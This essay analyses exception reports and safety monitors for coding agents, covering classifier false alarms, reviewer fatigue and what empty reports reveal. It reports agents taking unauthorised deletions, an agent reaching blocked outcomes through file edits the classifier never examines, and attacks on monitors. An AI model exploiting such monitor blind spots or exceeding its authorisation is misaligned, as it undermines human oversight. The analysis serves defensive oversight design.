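How often false denials reach the limit of three in a row depends mainly on whether they cluster. If errors were independent, three consecutive false denials would occur in only about one in 3,000 runs of 5,000 actions. But after a denial the agent usually tries another way to do the same thing, and the classifier may block that too. If each false denial raised the chance of another on the next attempt to 10%, an illustrative figure, nearly one run in five would reach the limit. Long chains are probably uncommon, since a false denial usually leads to only one retry, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they happen.

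*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives one customer figure, from a team at Gusto, a software company, that found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May. The article, published by Anthropic, treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. The figure cannot show that, because it does not separate correct denials from false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false denials alone would put a denial in 10% of sessions if the classifier examined about 26 actions in each. The figure does make it unlikely that most of these sessions resembled the running example, in which almost every session would contain a denial. One Gusto engineer in the article works in bursts of about twenty minutes.

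### How long runs are in practice

Much of the evidence for runs of thousands of actions comes from companies that advertise them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, built its model GLM-5.1 for long tasks. A Z.ai leader claims in VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* that agents could manage about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 can manage 1,700. *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*, a summary of Z.ai's results, describes a run in which the model made more than 6,000 tool calls to speed up a database.

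*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found much shorter runs among systems already in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on run length, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five.

| | Actions | Expected false flags at 0.4% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
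| Upper limit for 68% of the systems in Pan and colleagues | 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Lead agent in the run examined by Pilditch and colleagues | 554 | 2.2 | 89% |
| Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.1 | 1,700 | 6.8 | 99.9% |
| GLM-5.1's database run | 6,000 | 24 | almost 100% |

The figures for the long runs are probably too high, because many tool calls only read files and would skip a classifier like auto mode's. The figures also depend on whether the error rate applies to each tool call or each iteration. The database run had 655 iterations with about nine tool calls each, so a flagging step with the same error rate per iteration would raise fewer than three false flags instead of 24.

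The survey ran from July to October 2025, so longer runs may be more common by now. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. A system that pauses every ten steps can also take hundreds of steps on one task. Still, the short intervals were often deliberate, and teams said in interviews that they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable, and users could not wait long.

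A single ten-step run needs no exception report, but false flags add up when one person is responsible for many runs. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four auto mode sessions open in parallel. If four sessions were each like the running example, he would get about 80 false flags. An operator whose agent completes a thousand ten-step tasks a day is responsible for 10,000 actions. At a rate of 0.4%, those actions produce 40 false flags a day, even though 96% of the tasks produce none.

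## Too many flags for the reader

Review capacity is the number of flags that a reader can examine with care in the time available. If the reader has T minutes and a careful check takes t minutes, the capacity is

K = T / t,

and a report with more than K flags is a flood. At the illustrative two minutes per flag, an hour is enough for 30 flags. The full pipeline's 24 flags fit into that hour, while stage one's 429 would flood anyone.

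A reader can have enough time for the average report but not for every report. If false flags occur independently, about one report in ten has more than 30 entries. If they cluster, some reports can exceed 30 entries by far more. In the earlier example, where one run in ten produces most of the false flags, nine reports take about 18 minutes each and the tenth takes over five hours. A reader with an hour for each report can't finish the tenth, which covers the work that looked unusually suspicious, despite having time left over from the other nine.

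One reader may also have to oversee several runs. The Nuro engineer with four parallel sessions would get about 97 flags if each session were like the running example, and checking them would take more than three hours. To finish in one hour, he could check only 7.5 flags per run. About four of those would be real, so the flagging step could wrongly flag at most one ordinary action in 1,500, about a sixth of the measured 0.4% rate.

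Engineers who monitor industrial plants make the same calculation. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compares eleven detectors of tampering with plant equipment. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. Blakely fixed the 0.1% limit before seeing any results and leaves each control room to decide how many alarms it can tolerate. The study covers a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop, and a detector's alarm rate on one did not carry over to the other. A team that sets its threshold on test runs therefore still has to count the flags in real runs.

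### The reader as a second detector

Having time to check a flag does not guarantee that the reader will recognise a real event. The reader detection rate, d, is the chance that a human who sees a real event in the report recognises it as one. If r is the recall of the flagging step, the share of reportable events that a human ends up recognising is

r × d.

If a report has 83% recall and its reader recognises half the real events in it, the reader learns of about 42% of all reportable events. Raising recall to 100% would increase the number of real events in the report by a factor of 1.2. So if the longer report lowers the reader's detection rate by more than 17% of its former value, the reader will recognise fewer events than before, even if the report omits none.

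In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published a measurement of how well people spot dangerous agent actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it had no consequences.

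The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The 15% is more relevant to an exception report, whose reader sees only what the flagging step caught, but it differs little from the testers' overall rate of 13.6%.

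To apply these results to the running example, assume a reader recognises 17% of the real events among the first 50 flags and 5% of those further down. Both rates are borrowed from prompts, and the sudden drop at 50 is a simplification.

| | Full pipeline | Stage one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the report | 24 | 429 |
| Reportable events among them | 4.15 | 4.67 |
| Average reader detection rate (borrowed) | 17% | 6.4% |
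| Reportable events recognised, out of 5 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Share of all reportable events recognised | 14% | 6% |

The longer report contains more of the reportable events, but its reader recognises less than half as many as the reader of the shorter report. Even with the shorter report, the reader misses most events. Of the about five severe events in a hundred runs, the flagging step would catch four and the reader would recognise fewer than one.

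### How far the testers' results apply

The 14% is probably too pessimistic for someone who reads a report carefully. The example allows two minutes for each flag, and a person who investigates a command for two minutes should do better than one who clicks through prompts in the middle of other work. Refusing a prompt also interrupts that work, while flagged actions in a report are already finished. Each action is in the report because it looked wrong, and the entry can include the reason, while the testers had no such hint.

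They also had little at stake, since they worked in a study environment rather than on their own projects. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete real data. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to support its new default. Its article does not list the dangerous commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous command, some of the fall reflects their habits rather than the effect of the prompts. Anthropic also does not say how many testers are behind each figure. The overall 13.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%, so chance cannot explain the low detection rate.

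Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. But approval rates are weak evidence of inattention, because if one action in a thousand were reportable, a reader who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of single prompts, so people who approve nearly every prompt will still push back on plans. This is encouraging for exception reports, which resemble plans in that they arrive once, at a natural break, and cover a larger piece of work. However, a user can reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users detect problems.

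In another comparison, a model graded real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. It rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested harmful action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is consistent with people missing dangerous actions, but users who choose manual approval may also do different work.

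### A model of the tired reader

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how more human review could reduce safety by tiring the reviewer. The simulation uses 125 actions of a coding agent, mostly hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model score each action's risk. Actions above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, and the others run without review.

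The reviewer starts out perfect and gets worse after reaching capacity. With K for the capacity and m for the number of actions reviewed so far, the chance of recognising a dangerous action is

d(m) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, m − K)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Turan chose the slope and the floor rather than fitting them to data on people.

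A dangerous action can get through because its score is below the threshold for flagging or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, because the reviewer has more flags to read. The total number of misses is therefore smallest at an intermediate threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if all go to review |
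|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about people. The safest share to review also depends on the unusual test set, in which two thirds of the actions are dangerous.

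The same formula can replace the testers' detection rates in the running example. With a capacity of 25, the reader would recognise every real event among the full pipeline's 24 flags, or 83% of all reportable events. Among stage one's 429 flags, the average detection rate would be 28%, and the reader would recognise 26% of all reportable events. The testers' rates gave 14% for the full pipeline and 6% for stage one. The two calculations give very different results, and Anthropic's testers did worse at the start than Turan's simulated reviewer does when exhausted. In both calculations, the reader recognises at least twice as many events with the shorter report.

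Turan's study also points to a problem with the idea of a detection rate. Three language-model personas labelled the same 125 actions and agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Personas are a poor substitute for people, but real readers may differ in a similar way. Someone who dismisses a flag may understand it but disagree with the reporting rule, in which case more rest would not change their answer.

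### Why rare events are harder to recognise

Besides fatigue, another reason to expect a lower detection rate in a long report is that people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where people searched cluttered pictures for an object. When the researchers reduced the share of pictures containing the object from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

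For the reader of an exception report, the prevalence of real events is the report's precision, which is 17% with the full pipeline and 1.1% with stage one alone. Low precision therefore wastes the reader's time and can also make them less likely to recognise the real events they reach. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command in a whole session, so rarity may explain part of their poor result.

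Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People who miss rare targets can still tell a target from everything else about as well as before (their sensitivity did not change reliably), but they want more evidence before answering "present" (their criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations).

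The shift was larger when participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. Someone who investigates every flag gets similar feedback, and finds that most flags were false alarms. This could gradually make a conscientious reader too sceptical, although nobody in these experiments was reading reports on agents. The size of the shift is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

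Severe events are so rare that ordinary low-prevalence experiments may understate how often readers miss them. In the running example, about one flag in 580 (0.17%) concerns a severe event. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. A severe event might be easier to recognise than a small object in a picture, because the entry can name the production database that the agent deleted. An event that looks like routine maintenance would lack this advantage.

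Training does not remove the effect. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists in reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, but 12% of the same ones when cancers were common (*even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*).

Researchers have had little success in counteracting people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including pairing two searchers and forcing slower answers. The only one that increased detection of rare targets interrupted the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether their answers were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, which can cause harm in radiology. In an exception report, false alarms would mostly lead to a few minutes of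 unnecessary investigation, so letting readers practise on old reports with many known events might be worth trying. Why people miss rare targets is still in dispute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. If that is right, a shorter report should help even if its precision stays the same.

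### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have dealt with excessive alarms for years. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Most produced only a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

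Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%, not far below the 17% in the running example. Even the real alarms often needed no treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill if it lasts, and 12 of these, about one in 320, were life-threatening events.

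Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They recount a death in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit remembered hearing. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore alarms or turn them off when they should not. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes a lack of evidence on exactly how alarm fatigue grows with the number of alarms. Hospital data therefore cannot supply a slope for a fatigue formula like Turan's.

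Claude Code users turn off interruptions too. Anthropic reports that 62% of them have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Someone who stops opening exception reports will catch none of the problems those reports flag.

### Limiting the report to ten entries

Capping the number of entries is the simplest way to keep a report from getting too long. If the report may contain at most ten entries and the system picks them at random from about 24 flags, checking takes 20 minutes instead of 48. But each flagged event then has only a 10/24.13 chance of staying in the report, so recall falls from 83% to about 34%, for severe events as much as for the others.

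A random cap does not change precision, so real events are just as rare among the ten entries as among the 24. To make up for the lost entries, the reader's detection rate would have to rise by a factor of 2.4, for instance from 17% to 41%. Anthropic's results do not suggest that dropping 14 entries would produce such a gain, since both report lengths fall within what Anthropic treats as the early part of a session. In Turan's model, a reader with a capacity of 25 would gain nothing, because all 24 entries are within that capacity.

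A cap is more likely to hide a real event in the runs that exceed it most. In the clustered example, the tenth run has 159 flags, and a real event among them would have a 6% chance of getting into the report. The reader would see ten entries after every run, whether the system had dropped five flags or 149. A capped report should include the number of flags it left out, so that the reader knows when to open the full list.

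### Putting the likeliest events first

A perfect ranking would solve the problem by putting the four or so real flags at the top, so ten entries would be enough to keep recall at 83%. But a flagging step's own scores may be little help in telling real flags from false ones. Auto mode's classifier outputs only yes or no, so it does not rank its flags.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, by Yan and colleagues, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of a safety monitor and a set of agent runs. Of these alarms, 239 were false, and false and true alarms had similar scores. Among the 27 alarms that the monitors scored as least dangerous, about 5% of the total, 12 were false. A random selection of 27 would contain between 12 and 13 false alarms on average, so ranking by the monitors' scores did not help find them.

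Yan and colleagues propose a method that learns from unlabelled alarms and 40 runs per combination that are known to be safe. The main obstacle is that these safe runs did not set off the monitor, unlike the false alarms the method is meant to find. A ranking that only learned to recognise obviously safe runs would repeat the monitor's mistakes. The method therefore adjusts the safe examples to look more like runs that cause alarms, and combines the rankings of several separately trained models.

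An average of 22.67 of the first 27 alarms in the method's ranking were false, compared with 17 for the best competing method of the same type and 18 for a small language model that judged each run again. On a second collection of 4,054 alarms, the top 5% of the method's ranking contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the same competitor.

These are substantial gains for clearing false alarms from a queue, which is the method's purpose. They are less impressive for a reader of exception reports, who wants to see the real events first. If a team removed the 27 top-ranked alarms without checking them, it would get rid of about 23 false alarms and lose four real ones, but the share of false alarms in the queue would fall only from 47% to 45%. Removing the top 20%, or 104 alarms, would lower that share to 43% but lose 39 of the 271 real alarms.

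The method's average AUROC was 0.617, where a random order would score 0.5. If the running example's 24 flags could be ranked equally well, and scores for real and false flags followed bell curves of the same width, a report of the ten flags most likely to be real would have a recall of about 46%. This is better than the 34% for ten flags chosen at random but far below the 83% for the full list.

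A second check can put the flags in a more useful order. Stage one's 429 flags include the 24 that stage two confirmed. If those 24 came first, a reader with the testers' detection rates would recognise about 15% of all reportable events, compared with 6% if the flags were in random order. Reading the other 405 would take more than 13 hours and add less than one percentage point. The flags could also be sorted by severity, but judgements of severity can be wrong.

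### Grouping similar flags

Grouping flags shortens a report without deleting any, and it works best when many flags have the same cause. In the study by Drew and colleagues, one patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms that the nurse scientists checked. The electrical signal from the patient's heart was weak in most of the monitor's leads, so the monitor kept missing beats. One entry about that patient could have replaced almost half the list. For an agent, the shared cause might be a misunderstanding about what the user had allowed. If 155 false flags come from one misunderstanding, a single check could settle them in a few minutes instead of five hours.

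How much a group hides depends on what the flags in it have in common. A single entry for all 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms would have buried the 12 life-threatening events. Grouping the alarms by patient would have produced 183 entries, with those events in six of them, and raised the share of entries worth urgent attention from one in 320 to one in 30. Even then, a dangerous episode could be missed among a patient's false alarms unless the entry also gave the length of the longest episode.

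The same can happen with an agent's flags. Suppose an agent deletes 40 old branches from a code repository, and the flagging step marks every deletion. The agent had created 39 of the branches, and the other contained a colleague's unfinished work. If the report groups them as "40 branch deletions" and the reader opens five at random, the chance of finding the colleague's branch is 5/40, or 12.5%. Grouping the deletions by who created the branch would produce two entries, one of them only for the colleague's branch.

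## What an empty report does and does not show

A flood at least gives the reader something to check. An empty report looks like good news, and a run can produce one in three ways:

- Nothing that the reporting rule covers happened.
- A severe event happened, and the flagging step examined it without flagging it.
- A severe event happened by a route that the flagging step does not examine.

Empty reports all look the same, but how much one should reassure the reader depends on how often severe events happen and what share of them the flagging step would have caught.

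### The chance of a severe event after an empty report

Let s be the probability that a run contains a severe event and r the probability that the flagging step catches it. Suppose for now that no run contains more than one such event, that the report covers only severe events, and that there are no false alarms. A run without a severe event then always produces an empty report, and a run with one does so only if the flagging step misses it. Empty reports therefore make up 1 − s of all runs for the good reason and s × (1 − r) for the bad one. Dividing the bad share by the total gives

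P(severe event | no flag) = s × (1 − r) / (1 − s × r).

In the running example, about one run in twenty contains a severe event, so s is 5%. With 83% recall, the probability that a run with an empty report contains a severe event is 0.0085 / 0.9585, or about 0.9%. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of recall, over 1,000 runs with 50 severe events.

| Recall for severe events | Severe events flagged | Severe events unreported | Chance of a severe event after an empty report |
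|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 83% | 41.5 | 8.5 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 19% | 9.5 | 40.5 | 4.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5% |

The 83% comes from Anthropic's own test of auto mode and the 19% from an independent test described below. At 19% recall, an empty report raises a reader's confidence that nothing severe happened only from 95% to 96%.

An empty report multiplies the odds of a severe event by 1 − r, where r is recall. This divides the odds by about six at 83% recall and by 1.2 at 19%. A flag from the same full pipeline multiplies the odds that an action is reportable by 208, so its flags are much stronger evidence than its empty reports. For an empty report to lower the chance of a severe event from 5% to 0.1%, recall would have to be about 98%. Demonstrating that recall with 95% confidence would take more than 150 known severe events with no misses, and Anthropic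 had 52 overeager actions to test on.

Low recall also makes the record look cleaner. At 19% recall, a team would hear of fewer than ten severe events in 1,000 runs, compared with about 42 at 83% recall. If it assumed that those were all the severe events and that recall was still 83%, it would estimate the chance of a severe event after an empty report at about 0.2% instead of the true 4.1%.

### Silence in a report that has entries

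False alarms do not change the formula if they are equally likely in runs with and without a severe event, because the chance of having none then cancels out. But they make empty reports rare. The running example produces 20 false flags on average, and if these are independent, the chance of having none is about two in a billion. Someone who finds an empty report after such a run should suspect that the flagging step stopped working. If it never ran, recall was zero and the chance of a severe event is still 5%.

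The more usual case in the running example is a report with about 24 entries, none of which the reader considers severe. The relevant recall is then r × d, the share of severe events that the flagging step catches and the reader also recognises. If the reader recognises every real event, the chance that the run contained a severe event is the same 0.9%. With the 17% detection rate borrowed from Anthropic's testers, the combined recall is 14%, and that chance is 4.3% even after the reader has read the whole list.

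### Severe events outside the examined actions

A recall figure measured on examined actions says nothing about the rest of the log. If c is the share of severe events that happen in examined actions, overall recall is

c × r.

The running example avoids this complication by counting only examined actions. In a real log, severe events in unexamined actions add to the total, and even a better classifier cannot catch them.

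*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both factors for auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, deleting old code branches, restarting services and deleting stored files. These are ordinary tasks, and Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block include a similar case, in which an agent is told "cancel my job" and picks the closest match by name.

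The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many targets the wording could match, and whether the work affects production systems. A fixed rule determines what the user has authorised in each request, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job, and the agent must leave alone other jobs on the cluster with similar names.

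Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Examined and blocked | Examined and allowed | Never examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

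Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 64 of the 91 that were unauthorised (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that were authorised (31.9%). In the formula, c (the share of unauthorised actions that reached the classifier) was 64% and r (the share of those it blocked) was 30%, so overall recall was 19%.

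All 93 unexamined actions were file edits inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The benchmark keeps its lists of jobs, services and stored files in that directory, and when the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the list directly. The classifier would have reviewed a command to cancel somebody else's job, but it did not review an edit that removed the job's line from the file. Of the 78 unauthorised actions that got through in the file-deletion tasks, 49 were edits of this kind. Ji and colleagues think the agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the classifier.

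Even a classifier that caught every unauthorised action it examined would have missed these 51 edits. Overall recall would be 64%, and the chance of a severe event after an empty report would be 1.9%, twice the 0.9% implied by Anthropic's recall figure alone.

How often this happens outside the benchmark depends on what a project's files control. On many clusters, editing a local list of jobs would not cancel any of them. But some teams define their servers, permissions or data pipelines in files that an automated system then applies, and an edit to those files can do as much damage as a command. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is version control, which is a reasonable safeguard for people who read the changes, but exception reports are meant to save people from having to read them.

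### Events that the classifier examined and allowed

The exemption for file edits does not explain the other 64 misses. One likely cause is that Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input. The input shows that the agent is trying to cancel a particular job, but it leaves out the query result that would show who owns the job. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback.

The classifier also seems to respond to how broad a command looks. Auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, compared with 78% when the wording could match many. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, and the pattern is weaker within a single kind of task. Still, deleting one colleague's branch looks like ordinary tidying, while deleting several branches at once stands out more. An empty report may therefore be least informative about small, precise mistakes,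 which can still be severe if, for example, the deleted branch held a month of unsaved work.

Sometimes the command contains no sign of the damage. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a program called "tool". The program deploys the project but also replaces one of the project's source files with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested. In another case, a database migration that the user had asked for also dropped three tables. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the approver what changed. This was enough to block both commands, and it added 0.5 seconds to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

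### Why the 81% is not the usual miss rate

Ji and colleagues designed AmPermBench as a stress test. Authorised and unauthorised targets sit side by side with similar names, and more than half of the agent's actions were unauthorised, compared with one reportable action in a thousand in the running example. They say the 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and they attribute the gap to the different workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's measurement. They tested one model, ran each request once and used simulated command-line programs. A second model, Claude Opus, judged which actions were unauthorised, and a human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

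Auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions when the request was an explicit command and 88% when it was a vague hint, with no steady trend in between. Vague wording therefore explains only part of the result. It probably mattered more that the wrong targets were close to the right ones, which is fairly common in a shared cluster or repository.

The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. It now checks whether a repository has uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the system, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo attacked again with cases that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic reports that, on those new cases, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about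 2% of those that the earlier version caught. The miss rate over all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Those attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so they are weak evidence about an agent that misunderstands a request to tidy up. The extra information about uncommitted work should help in some of those cases. Anthropic lists no changes to the exemption for file edits.

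For ordinary coding in a private repository, the 83% is probably the better guide to what an empty report is worth. An empty report is likely to be worth much less when the task is cleaning up resources that several people share, and 19% is the only measurement from a test built for that work.

### How a limit on false alarms can silence a monitor

A team tired of being flooded with reports will usually set a limit on false alarms. Applying this limit to whole runs can make a monitor miss most of what it would otherwise catch, as in Raghav's experiment, and sometimes all of it.

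In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted to hijack an agent, one monitor that read the model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.92, so it scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one about 92% of the time. Gao then set an alarm threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, and the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

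The two results are compatible because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, while a strict threshold depends only on the safe cases with the highest scores. Suppose that seven of 100 safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 93 score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is then 0.93. A limit of 5% allows at most five safe cases to raise an alarm, but any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe case would also flag all seven. The monitor therefore catches no unsafe cases at that limit, though it could catch all of them with a limit of 10%.

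Gao's monitor did not recover as well, catching only four of the 38 unsafe cases at the 10% limit. The contrast with its AUROC of 0.92 is larger because the two results use different units. The AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while each case in the alarm test consists of ten attempts, and the highest-scoring safe attempt determines whether the case counts as a false alarm. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and labels the test as having too few.

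At the 5% limit, the monitor raised no alarms in the 82 cases, so its false-alarm rate was zero. But 38 of the 82 cases (46%) contained an unsafe attempt, and someone who learned only that the monitor was silent would still have to put the chance that a case contained one at 46%.

### Too little data to set a threshold

Gao's audit also covers ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent operates business software through a browser. The monitor there had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were too few safe examples to set a usable threshold.

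Suppose a team has m independent safe runs and sets the threshold at their highest score. It wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of new safe runs will score higher. The threshold is too low only if all m runs happen to come from the lower 95% of scores, which has probability 0.95^m. For that probability to be at most 5%, m has to be at least 59. At the same confidence, limiting the share of new safe runs above the threshold to 10% takes 29 runs, and limiting it to 1% takes 299.

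Gao had only 23 harmless runs to calibrate on, and the rule needs at least 59, so it set the threshold at infinity and no score could trigger an alarm. He records this as an abstention, because a false-alarm rate of zero would wrongly suggest that the monitor had worked. A team that has just deployed a new agent for long tasks could easily have fewer than 59 harmless runs. If its software also sets the threshold at infinity, and does so without a warning, every report will be empty.

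### When the scores are too coarse

More data does not help if the scores take only a few values. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. One version is a neural network with a continuous risk score. The other is a simplified model, meant to be easier to inspect, that assigns each point of a run to one of a few states, each with a fixed risk. Both had to keep false alarms to a nominal 10% of successful runs.

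The neural network detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The simplified model raised no alerts in 25 of 72 evaluations (three training runs for each of 24 combinations of benchmark and prediction horizon). Those 25 were all 12 evaluations on WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, and 13 on SkillsBench.

On WebArena, Huang and colleagues set the threshold using 136 successful runs, of which at most 12 could exceed it. But between 15 and 62 of those runs passed through the state with the highest risk, so alerts on that state would have caused more than 12 false alarms. The rule therefore placed the threshold above the highest risk, and no state could trigger an alert. The neural network didn't have this problem because nearly every run had a different highest score, so the threshold could fall between them.

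The simplified model could still tell risky runs from safe ones. On WebArena, it scored at least 90% as high as the neural network on a standard measure of ranking quality. On SkillsBench, simplifying the model less, to 80 or more states instead of about 13, reduced silent evaluations from 13 to one.

Exception reports can have the same problem if the flagging step grades actions as low, medium or high risk. If it rates 0.5% of ordinary actions as high risk and the team's limit on false positives is 0.4%, the report must exclude even the actions rated high, leaving it empty. Auto mode's classifier gives only a yes or no, so a team that wanted 0.1% false positives instead of 0.4% could not achieve that by moving a threshold. The only stricter setting is to flag nothing, so the team would have to change the classifier's instructions or add another check.

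A report can make these failures visible by stating how many actions the flagging step examined, how many it skipped and by what rule, and what threshold was in force. A report that reads "No flags among 5,000 examined actions; 2,300 file edits not examined" is less reassuring than an empty one, but it shows the reader where to look for missed problems.

### How NASA's managers stopped hearing about safety problems

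A reporting rule can result in no reports even when people have already found the problem. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners had noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

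At NASA, Level II managed the whole shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center. Level III consisted of project offices, including the booster office at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Before 1983, Level III had to report all problems, trends and completed fixes to Level II, except those involving hardware not critical to flight. In March 1983 a directive narrowed the requirement to problems with hardware that several projects shared or with the physical connections between different projects' parts. Level III no longer had to report flight safety problems, schedule problems or trends.

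Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, who had submitted the change, later said he was trying to streamline the system. He thought the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. Streamlining is a natural response to a report that has become too long.

The Commission checked what reached Level II afterwards. Throughout 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent monthly lists of open problems to many people, but to none of Level II's managers. At Johnson, one copy went to an engineer in the flight control division, and a contractor received statistics on the problems without the descriptions.

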